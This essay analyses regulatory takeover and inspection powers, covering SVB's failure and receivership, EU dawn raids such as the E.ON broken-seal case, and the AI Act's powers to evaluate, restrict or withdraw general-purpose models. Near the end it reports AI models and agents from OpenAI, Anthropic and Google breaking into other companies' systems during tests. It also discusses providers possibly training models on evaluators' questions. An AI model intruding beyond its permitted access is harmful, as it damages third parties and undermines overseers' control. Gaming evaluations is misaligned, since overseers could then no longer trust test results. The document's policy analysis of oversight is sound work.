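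At 1.8%, the bank is below the threshold, and the regulator must within 90 days appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator, who tries to keep the bank going. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would work better, and it must renew this decision every 90 days. If the bank's average capital ratio is still below the threshold in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell below, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are clearly recovering. The bank in the example still has $17 million of capital when the first 90 days begin. Congress wanted regulators to close banks before their capital ran out, so that the insurance fund would lose less.

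None of these steps applied to SVB, which reported plenty of capital. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, whose market value fell as interest rates rose in 2022. The rules let SVB leave those losses out of its regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. Suppose the bank in the example has no bad loans but owns $300 million of bonds that have lost a fifth of their market value. Its official ratio is still 7%. If withdrawals force it to sell the bonds, it loses $60 million and its ratio drops to about 1%, below every level at which regulators would have had to step in.

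The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB's reported capital in December 2022 would have been $1.9 billion lower under the rules in force before 2019, which would have made the bank count some of its losses on bonds. The 1991 law also lets a regulator move an unsafe bank down a category regardless of its capital ratio, after offering it a hearing. But an official has to decide to do that, and Congress had introduced the thresholds because officials tended to delay such decisions.

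### The run

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups that shared the same investors and advisers. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits.

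On 10 March, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation took possession of SVB and appointed the FDIC as receiver, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). As receiver, the FDIC controlled the bank and had to pay its creditors in an order set by law. On 12 March, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that they would protect all depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit.

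The next day the FDIC moved the deposits and nearly all the assets to a bridge bank, a temporary bank under its control, run by a chief executive it had chosen. The takeover worked well. Customers could use their accounts again that Monday, and two weeks later another bank, First Citizens, bought the deposits and loans.

### Thirty-one open findings

Supervision had gone much worse. In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", but added that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

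SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had issued six of them in November 2021, about how it managed liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three that criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and in November 2022 they issued one that found its models of interest-rate risk unreliable. The examiners had seen the records, understood much of what was wrong and told the bank.

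Supervisors were slow to go further. They did not downgrade SVB until August 2022, partly because they were reluctant to reverse the satisfactory rating their colleagues had given it in 2021. They planned a memorandum of understanding, a mild measure, but were still working on it after more than seven months. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's draft *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) is dated 10 March, the day SVB closed.

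Fed staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they dropped an earlier memorandum on SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Officials in San Francisco usually sought Washington's agreement before changing a rating. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew quickly. The reviewers also blamed a 2018 law and a 2019 Fed rule, which had delayed stricter standards for banks of SVB's size.

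This was the Fed's account of its own failure, written in less than seven weeks by staff who had not supervised SVB directly. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that a longer review might lead to different conclusions. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that the Fed hired a consulting firm to conduct an outside review, which Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's post, had wanted since 2023.

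*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the consultants' first results on 18 September. They found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. They blamed the delay in acting on a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and on confusion over who could decide. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, they denied that the looser rules or the previous leadership had caused the delay.

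That denial warrants caution. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the Fed vice chair who had designed the 2019 changes, which Bowman had voted for. Campbell (2026) also explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary report mainly assesses three earlier government reviews. But the Fed's critics and defenders agree on the central point that supervisors had the information and did not act on it in time.

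Examiners may also have looked at the wrong things. In October, Bowman said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB since 2019 had addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This seems to conflict with the Fed's own list, which includes the findings on liquidity and interest rates. Judging by their titles, however, those findings dealt with plans, models and tests, so SVB could have answered them by improving its paperwork without changing its bond holdings. A witness had made a similar complaint in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), arguing that examiners already had considerable powers and had become distracted from the risks that cause banks to fail.

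Bowman wants to fix this by making particular people answerable for decisions. She is reorganising Fed supervision into five regions, each with one leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). That could help, but examiners also need to know that their superiors will support them. In January 2026, Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Three years after the collapse, two Democratic lawmakers wrote that the Fed had not used its powers against SVB's executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Queried Over SVB Executives Probe by Sen. Warren* (2026).

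### Seizure first, hearing later

California took SVB from its owners without first holding a hearing. Depositors who learned of a hearing would have rushed to withdraw whatever money was left. The Supreme Court accepted this reason for acting without a hearing in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). In that case, shareholders of a savings association in Long Beach, California, sued after a federal commissioner put a conservator in charge of it without a hearing.

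Justice Robert Jackson called this "a drastic procedure" but upheld it. He reasoned that a bank could not keep its customers' confidence during an open investigation, that regulators had nearly always acted this way, and that the rules gave the association a hearing afterwards. He added that its owners could not benefit from a charter from Congress and then object to its conditions.

When a federal regulator appoints a receiver, the bank generally has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the receiver, and California law also allows a court challenge. In the meantime, federal law bars judges from restraining the FDIC's work as receiver, so the owners usually cannot stop a sale, which in SVB's case took 17 days.

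Owners can also try to recover money. Shareholders receive whatever remains after depositors and other creditors are paid, often nothing. They have little hope of compensation for the seizure itself. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court found no taking of property, because people who go into banking know that regulators may close their bank. SVB's parent company, which went bankrupt a week after the seizure, brought a narrower claim against the FDIC, for nearly $2 billion that it had kept on deposit at SVB.

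### Taking over an AI developer

Suppose Congress gave an agency the same powers over frontier developers, and after several serious incidents the agency decided to replace one developer's management over a weekend.

The agency would have no charter to revoke, and the developer would never have accepted inspection or takeover as a condition of getting one. Jackson's point about enjoying a charter would therefore not apply to the developer. The agency could still argue that a hearing would give the developer time to do harm, but it could not point to a long custom of seizing software companies.

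It would also have no capital ratio by which to judge when to act. Advocates of licensing have a good reply to both problems. Congress could require a licence to train or release the most capable models, make inspection and takeover conditions of that licence, and specify in it what would trigger them. A developer that applied would then have consented to these conditions, much as a bank's owners do.

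The triggers would need to be chosen carefully, because the danger of an AI model is far harder to measure than a bank's capital, and even SVB's capital ratio looked healthy just before the run. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer can argue for months about what a result means. It would be safer to rely on events that are hard to dispute, such as a refusal to give inspectors access or a serious finding left open for more than 90 days. Under the 90-day rule, the liquidity findings of November 2021 would have forced a decision about SVB by early 2022. But examiners might hesitate to issue a finding if they knew it could force such a decision.

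Licensing would not make the company easier to run. FDIC staff close banks regularly. ABA Banking Journal reported that in September 2026 California regulators closed Nano Banc, in Irvine, and appointed the FDIC as receiver, and that a bank in Utah agreed to take nearly all the deposits. This works because banks are fairly alike and other banks want their customers. Few officials could run a frontier developer, and its most likely buyers would be its competitors. A receiver would also depend on engineers who are free to resign. The FDIC offered SVB's staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, which might not keep engineers whom rivals want to hire. An order to shut a model down, as some American legislators have proposed, would need far less expertise.

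The model is the hardest thing to seize. Anyone who copies its weights has the model, whereas a banker who copies the list of deposits does not gain the money. Officials would have to secure the servers before anyone at the company knew they were coming, and even then they could not rule out a copy elsewhere. They could look for one in large data centres, because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to serve many users. But other companies own many of those data centres, and some are in countries where an American receiver has no authority.

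## Unannounced inspections in EU competition law: the E.ON seal case

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can inspect companies that never agreed to inspection, whereas a bank's owners accept examination when they take a charter. The Commission enforces EU competition law, which forbids companies from fixing prices with rivals or abusing a dominant position. When it suspects a breach, its officials may arrive unannounced at a company's offices, in what lawyers call a dawn raid. Unlike American workplace inspectors, they can require a company to admit them without a judge's warrant.

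### Authorisation or decision

The powers come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), in force since May 2004. Article 20 lets the Commission inspect companies in two ways. In the first, its officials bring a simple written authorisation that states the subject and purpose of the visit. The company may refuse without penalty, but if it agrees, it must show complete records, and the Commission can fine it if it withholds any of them.

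Alternatively, the Commission can order the inspection by a formal decision, which the company must accept. The decision states the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date, warns of the penalties for refusal, and tells the company that it can challenge the order in the EU's courts. Filing a challenge does not keep the inspectors out. The Commission does not have to try a voluntary inspection first. In 1980 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the electronics company National Panasonic, which had complained that officials came to its English offices with a decision and no warning.

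Under either kind of inspection, officials may enter business premises, land and vehicles, examine business records in any medium, and take copies. They may seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. They may ask staff to explain facts and documents, and record the answers. They need a national judge's permission before searching a director's home.

A company facing an inspection decision must actively assist. According to European Commission guidance (2021), inspectors may search servers, laptops and phones, and staff may have to block email accounts, disconnect computers from the network or provide administrator access. American law has no settled equivalent of this duty to assist.

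### When a company refuses

Commission officials have no power to force their way into a building. If a company resists, Article 20(6) requires the member state to help the officials, with police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge's permission before police use force, and the Commission can have national officials get it in advance.

The regulation also sets financial penalties as percentages of the company's total turnover in the previous business year. The last column shows the amounts for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

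| Conduct | Maximum penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an inspection ordered by decision, showing incomplete records or breaking a seal | 1% of annual turnover | €100 million |
| Continuing to refuse | 5% of average daily turnover for each day | About €1.4 million a day |
| Breaking the competition rules themselves | 10% of annual turnover | €1 billion |

Penalties used to be much smaller. In January 1987, inspectors investigating a suspected plastics cartel went to Hoechst, a German chemical company, with a Commission decision ordering an inspection. Hoechst refused to let them in without a judicial warrant, and refused twice more that month. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor) a day, the maximum allowed at the time. A Frankfurt court at first declined to issue a search warrant but granted one at the end of March, and the inspectors entered on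 2 April.

Hoechst kept the Commission's inspectors out for ten weeks. Its daily penalties totalled only 55,000 ECU, which a large company could easily afford. Hoechst ended its refusal because of a warrant backed by the police.

### The seal in Munich

In May 2006, the Commission inspected energy companies in six member states, according to Agence Europe's *Commission confirms having sent letter of grievances to E.ON Energie* (2006). One was E.ON Energie, part of the German energy group E.ON. The inspectors reached its Munich offices at three in the afternoon and did not finish that day. They had not copied the documents they had gathered or listed them all, so they left them in a room E.ON had provided and locked and sealed the door. The law firm Fieldfisher notes that an E.ON representative signed a record of the sealing after the inspectors had explained what the seal meant and the consequences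 of breaking it.

The seal was a plastic sticker. If someone peeled it off, the word "VOID" would appear permanently on its surface, though the sticker would not tear. When the inspectors returned the next morning, "VOID" was visible on the seal. According to EUbusiness, 20 other master keys to the room were in circulation.

E.ON denied that anyone had opened the door. It suggested that a cleaner had wiped the seal with a cleaning product, or that the sticker had not stuck properly. The Commission rejected these explanations and fined E.ON €38 million on 30 January 2008 (EUbusiness, *Commission fine on E.ON for breach of seal during inspection*, 2008). It was the first fine for breach of a seal.

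E.ON appealed to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and lost in December 2010. The judges held that the Commission had to prove only that the seal was broken, not that anyone had entered the room or touched the files. Negligence was enough. E.ON had been told what the seal was for and "was required to take all necessary measures to prevent any tampering" (quoted by Out-Law).

Fining E.ON without proof that it had taken documents may seem harsh, since nobody showed that the company had gained anything, but requiring that proof would have been unworkable. The inspectors had no complete list of the documents, so they could not have checked whether any were missing. A proof requirement would also have made companies less likely to be fined if they removed evidence thoroughly.

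E.ON appealed to the Court of Justice, arguing among other things that the General Court had reversed the burden of proof. The Court held that the Commission had produced evidence of a broken seal, and that a company offering an innocent explanation must support it with evidence. It dismissed the appeal on 22 November 2012, six and a half years after the inspection (*E.ON Energie AG v Commission*, 2012).

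The €38 million fine was large for a damaged seal, but it was only about 0.14% of E.ON's annual turnover. That implies a turnover of roughly €27 billion, so the Commission could have fined E.ON up to €270 million for the seal, or up to €2.7 billion for a cartel. A company with incriminating files might well prefer a €38 million fine to letting inspectors see them. According to Crowell's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* (2010), the General Court upheld the fine partly because companies must not profit from breaking seals.

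The wider investigation of E.ON continued despite the broken seal. In November 2008, to settle the Commission's concerns about the German electricity market, E.ON made binding commitments to sell its high-voltage grid and about 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity.

### Deleted WhatsApp messages

By the 2020s, the evidence inspectors wanted was often on phones. In March 2023 the Commission inspected several fragrance companies suspected of colluding. At International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company with a French subsidiary, inspectors asked to look at some employees' phones. After learning of the inspection, a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, and the inspectors noticed the deletion, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*.

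The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million in June 2024. It treated the deletion as a breach of the duty of active cooperation, which requires a company to make available all information on the subject of the inspection (European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024)). The Commission halved the fine from 0.3% of IFF's turnover because the company admitted the deletion and helped to recover the messages.

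The deleted message could be recovered partly because the inspectors were in the room with the phone soon after the deletion. A cartel also involves at least two companies, so a message deleted from one phone may survive on another. The Commission encourages rivals to hand over such copies by waiving the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Rivals could not help in this way if only one company held the records, as with a developer's internal tests of its own model.

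### What judges will check

Hoechst also challenged the inspection in court, arguing that its offices deserved the same protection as a home. The Court of Justice disagreed in 1989, but held that EU law protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. A national judge asked to approve the use of force could therefore check that the Commission's decision was genuine and that the force was not excessive, but could not decide whether the inspection was necessary.

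The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg then went further. It hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court, but the EU's judges take account of its rulings. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), road-building companies complained that French officials had entered their offices and seized thousands of documents without a judge's permission. The court held that the right to respect for one's home can cover a company's premises, and that France had violated this right by giving its officials very broad powers with too few safeguards.

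Six months later, the Court of Justice adjusted its position in *Roquette Frères*, a case involving a French starch maker. It held that a national judge could ask the Commission why it suspected the company, how serious the suspected offence was and how the company was involved. The judge still could not demand the evidence in the Commission's file or rule on whether the inspection was needed. Article 20(8) of the 2003 regulation sets much the same rules, which stop 27 national court systems from reaching different conclusions about one European investigation.

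An inspection that begins without a judge's approval is lawful only if a court can examine it properly afterwards. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), Czech competition officials inspected a bakery company without a warrant and fined it for refusing to let them examine some of its documents. The company could challenge the fine, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights because no court had fully reviewed whether the inspection was necessary or how far it went.

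In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the German railway company argued that the Commission should have obtained a warrant before inspecting it. The Court of Justice rejected this because Deutsche Bahn could challenge the inspection in court afterwards. But the Court annulled two later inspections. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint against a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary. They found documents on that subject, and the Commission used them to order the other two inspections. Inspectors may follow up evidence outside an inspection's stated subject only if they come across it by accident.

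The Commission also needs reasonable grounds for every part of an inspection. In 2012 the General Court partly annulled an inspection decision against the cable maker Nexans because it covered all electric cables, while the Commission had evidence only about high-voltage underwater and underground cables. In July 2025 the court partly annulled a decision against the tyre maker Michelin because the evidence did not support suspicion for the whole period under investigation. The Commission cannot use documents gathered under an annulled decision, so it has a strong reason to write its decisions narrowly.

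Companies have been less successful at stopping inspectors from copying data in bulk. Nexans objected when inspectors copied whole hard drives and took them to Brussels to search. The Court of Justice allowed this in 2020, given that the company's lawyers could be present for the search and the Commission kept only relevant documents. Inspectors may not examine letters between a company and its independent lawyers, but they may examine advice from in-house lawyers. Staff must answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot force them to admit that the company broke the law.

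### Revising the 2003 rules

The Commission wants to update these powers. It acknowledged in *EU Antitrust procedural rules* (2025) that the digital economy had strained tools designed for paper-based investigations. According to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), the Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 on options including orders to preserve evidence, fully remote inspections, access to data in the cloud and compulsory interviews. At present it can hold a formal interview outside an inspection only if the interviewee agrees.

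A preservation order would be useful where staff might delete messages before inspectors arrive, and remote inspection would be useful where a company keeps little in its European offices. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) describes the views of 73 respondents, including companies, law firms and associations. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* (2026) reports that they would generally accept wider powers only with tighter safeguards. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, and member states were not due to agree on a text until at least 2027 (MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025)). Even on that timetable, the 2003 powers would remain in force for some time.

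The Commission also wants similar powers in consumer law. On 11 November 2026 it proposed letting its officials inspect large companies suspected of widespread breaches and require them to explain their IT systems and algorithms. National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* lists proposed penalties of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for a breach and up to 5% of average daily worldwide income for continued defiance. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet approved the plan.

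### Why companies open the door

Few companies now refuse an inspection as Hoechst did. A refusal would delay the inspection by a few hours or days until the police came, and the penalties for refusing increase with the company's turnover. The company also usually has bank accounts and property in Europe, which officials can seize if it does not pay a Commission fine, because these fines are enforceable in national courts.

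The Commission's power to enter premises applies only within the EU, so it can raid IFF's French offices but not the parent company's headquarters in New York. But it can sometimes reach foreign data through a European office. In April 2024 it inspected the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a separate law on foreign subsidies that gives it similar inspection powers. The subsidiaries objected to giving access to employees' emails held on servers in China. In August 2024 the General Court's president refused to suspend the demand, and the subsidiaries' appeal against his order failed in 2025.

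OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, where the Commission could carry out a competition inspection with the help of the Irish police. It would need to suspect a breach of competition law, and could not use the inspection as a pretext for checking whether a model was dangerous. The EU's AI Act gives it access to models for that purpose. Inspectors could seal a room in the Dublin office and demand passwords from staff. If the people who controlled the model weights were in San Francisco and refused to help, the Commission could fine the company but could not use the Irish police to force entry in California.

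## The European Union's powers over AI model providers

The European Commission can examine AI models under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Part of the Act governs companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act calls these companies providers. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the rules to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, therefore have to follow them in the EU.

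All providers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and follow EU copyright law. If a model is capable enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, it relied on informal contact and a voluntary code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not.

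### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, usually starting with a request for information. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

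Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows this on two grounds. The office may check compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. On the second ground it does not have to send questions first, so a provider cannot delay an evaluation by answering slowly.

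The office can do the testing with its own staff or appoint outside experts. Before asking for access, it may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal tests and safeguards.

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, a recall would mean little more than switching it off for Europe. If the provider has published the weights, a recall can hardly work, because nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies.

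A provider can try to avoid such measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to competition law, under which E.ON agreed to sell its grid. The Act calls all these measures requests, including the withdrawal of a model, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine.

### How large the fine can be

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion.

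Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, it favours companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion one year to €20 billion the next, the maximum fine in the second year is €150 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover.

Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million for providers that break the rules, ignore an information request or obstruct an evaluation. Mondaq gives these figures, but Christoph incorrectly gives 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or denying access to a model. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

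Under competition law, obstructing an inspection can cost a company far less than the cartel it hides. An AI provider cannot lower its maximum fine in this way, because the maximum is the same for withholding access to a model as for breaking the rules. However, Article 101 sets no rate for daily penalties. A competition inspector can make a refusal more expensive every day, whereas an AI provider that has already paid a fine for withholding access might keep withholding it until the Commission started a second case.

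### What evaluators can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the connection that lets outside software use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording left much room for dispute about what a provider had to hand over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, gives the details.

Under its Article 2, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, components and conditions of access, along with a deadline. It can ask for:

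- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure on which the provider runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not reasonably demand the weights to check a copyright policy. But the provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the work, and the decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. These rules address several ways an unwilling developer could spoil a test. Access to the hosting infrastructure would also help evaluators check that they are testing the version customers use.

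The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could read the evaluators' questions might train the model to answer those questions well. But without logs, the provider might never find out if someone stole an evaluator's credentials and used them to copy the model's weights. The regulation also does not specify whether evaluators work on the provider's machines or receive a copy of the model.

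Outside experts must protect the information they see and maintain adequate security. The Commission must consider shared owners, staff or resources when judging their independence, along with any contract with the provider or one of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert in writing. The independence criteria could make recruitment difficult, since the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is small, according to Christoph, and AI companies are the obvious customers for their services.

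### Urgent orders and the provider's defences

Article 5(3), the most drastic provision in the implementing regulation, lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The Commission therefore could not use Article 5(3) against a dangerous model that complied with the Act.

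The article does not provide for a hearing beforehand or limit how long the order lasts. A provider could ask the EU's courts to suspend the order, and would have a reasonable argument that the Commission had no authority to create the power. Parliament and the member states authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that bans a product seems to go beyond procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the interim order only lets it do so sooner. No court has ruled on whether the Commission had this authority.

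Providers have more protection once the Commission is preparing a fine. It must first send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. For information requests and demands for access, the Commission instead sets the deadline case by case and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons.

After receiving the findings, the provider gets every document in the Commission's file that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers, but they may not show it to their client. This is useful when the evidence includes a rival's documents.

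The provider's own secrets get similar treatment. The provider must mark what it considers confidential and, if asked, justify each claim. If the Commission wants to disclose marked information anyway, the provider has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons in a formal decision.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

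### Can officials enter the building?

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation lets officials enter a provider's premises to examine a general-purpose model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July, created a power of entry for AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

A system, such as ChatGPT, is the product built around a model, such as GPT-6 Astra. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the new Article 75a lets the Office's officials carry out remote or on-site inspections. They may enter business premises "located in the Union", examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms.

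While member states were negotiating the text, Agence Europe noted that these powers resembled those in competition law. The rules on police assistance and on what a national judge may check are also much the same as in competition law. Refusing an inspection can lead to a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income for each day.

Mondaq also interprets the power of entry as limited to these systems. That limit may be harder to maintain in practice, because the same engineers in the same office often work on both a model and the chatbot that uses it. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a chatbot makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. Its inspectors search the developer's Dublin office for the chatbot's safety tests and come across a report on the underlying model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

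Under Article 75a, the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The rules for models are part of the Act, so the office could argue that it may use a report about a model that its inspectors find while inspecting a chatbot. The developer would cite the *Deutsche Bahn* ruling on documents outside an inspection's stated subject. If EU judges apply the same principle here, the office could follow up the report if its inspectors found it by accident, but it could not inspect the chatbot as an excuse to investigate the model.

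### Mythos and the limits of asking

Before August 2026, the Commission had to ask developers for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, after "four to five meetings" with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected technology and security companies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it.

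Some of this looks like reluctance on Anthropic's part, but the evidence is thin. When a reporter asked Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he avoided the question and spoke of "good exchanges" with the company. He also gave no specifics when journalists asked how the Commission would keep such a model secure. A developer might reasonably have wanted to know that before agreeing.

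The Commission did not get to test Mythos until months after the US government issued export control orders, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and followed the process at first hand, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

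One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq reports that these companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

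The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking it need not reply. Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding, with a fine of up to 3% for ignoring one.

By then the Commission also had a reason to ask about security. On 31 July its officials had said OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed them privately about their models' break-ins at other companies before announcing the break-ins publicly. An official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

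In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the report, they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, noting that her outlet had not verified it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies.

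In November she told reporters in Lisbon that the largest companies had answered the first requests and that the office was analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

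Her account includes only a first round of questions and the one on 6 November, so the October reports may describe the August requests, perhaps with some follow-up, rather than a separate round. If "investigating" meant formal proceedings, it was probably too strong a word, because in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could do next.

Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their AI agents were doing. An evaluation might reveal more, because the evaluators could examine the model and its containment directly.

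None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, reports an evaluation under Article 92, a formal decision against a provider or a fine. Four months is not long, however. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for online platforms in 2023, it opened cases against several large companies fairly quickly, but Christoph points out that it fined none of them in the first year.

A shortage of staff may slow enforcement further. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people. By October the office had about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough.

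### Incidents during testing

Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to what a model does in a test.

One argument against applying the AI Act to models that have not been placed on the EU market is that a provider's duties depend on that placement. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development that take place before it. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament agree that the Act does not cover these models, but they consider this a gap. They say it leaves Europeans "unprotected", and they criticise the EU for dropping a plan that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

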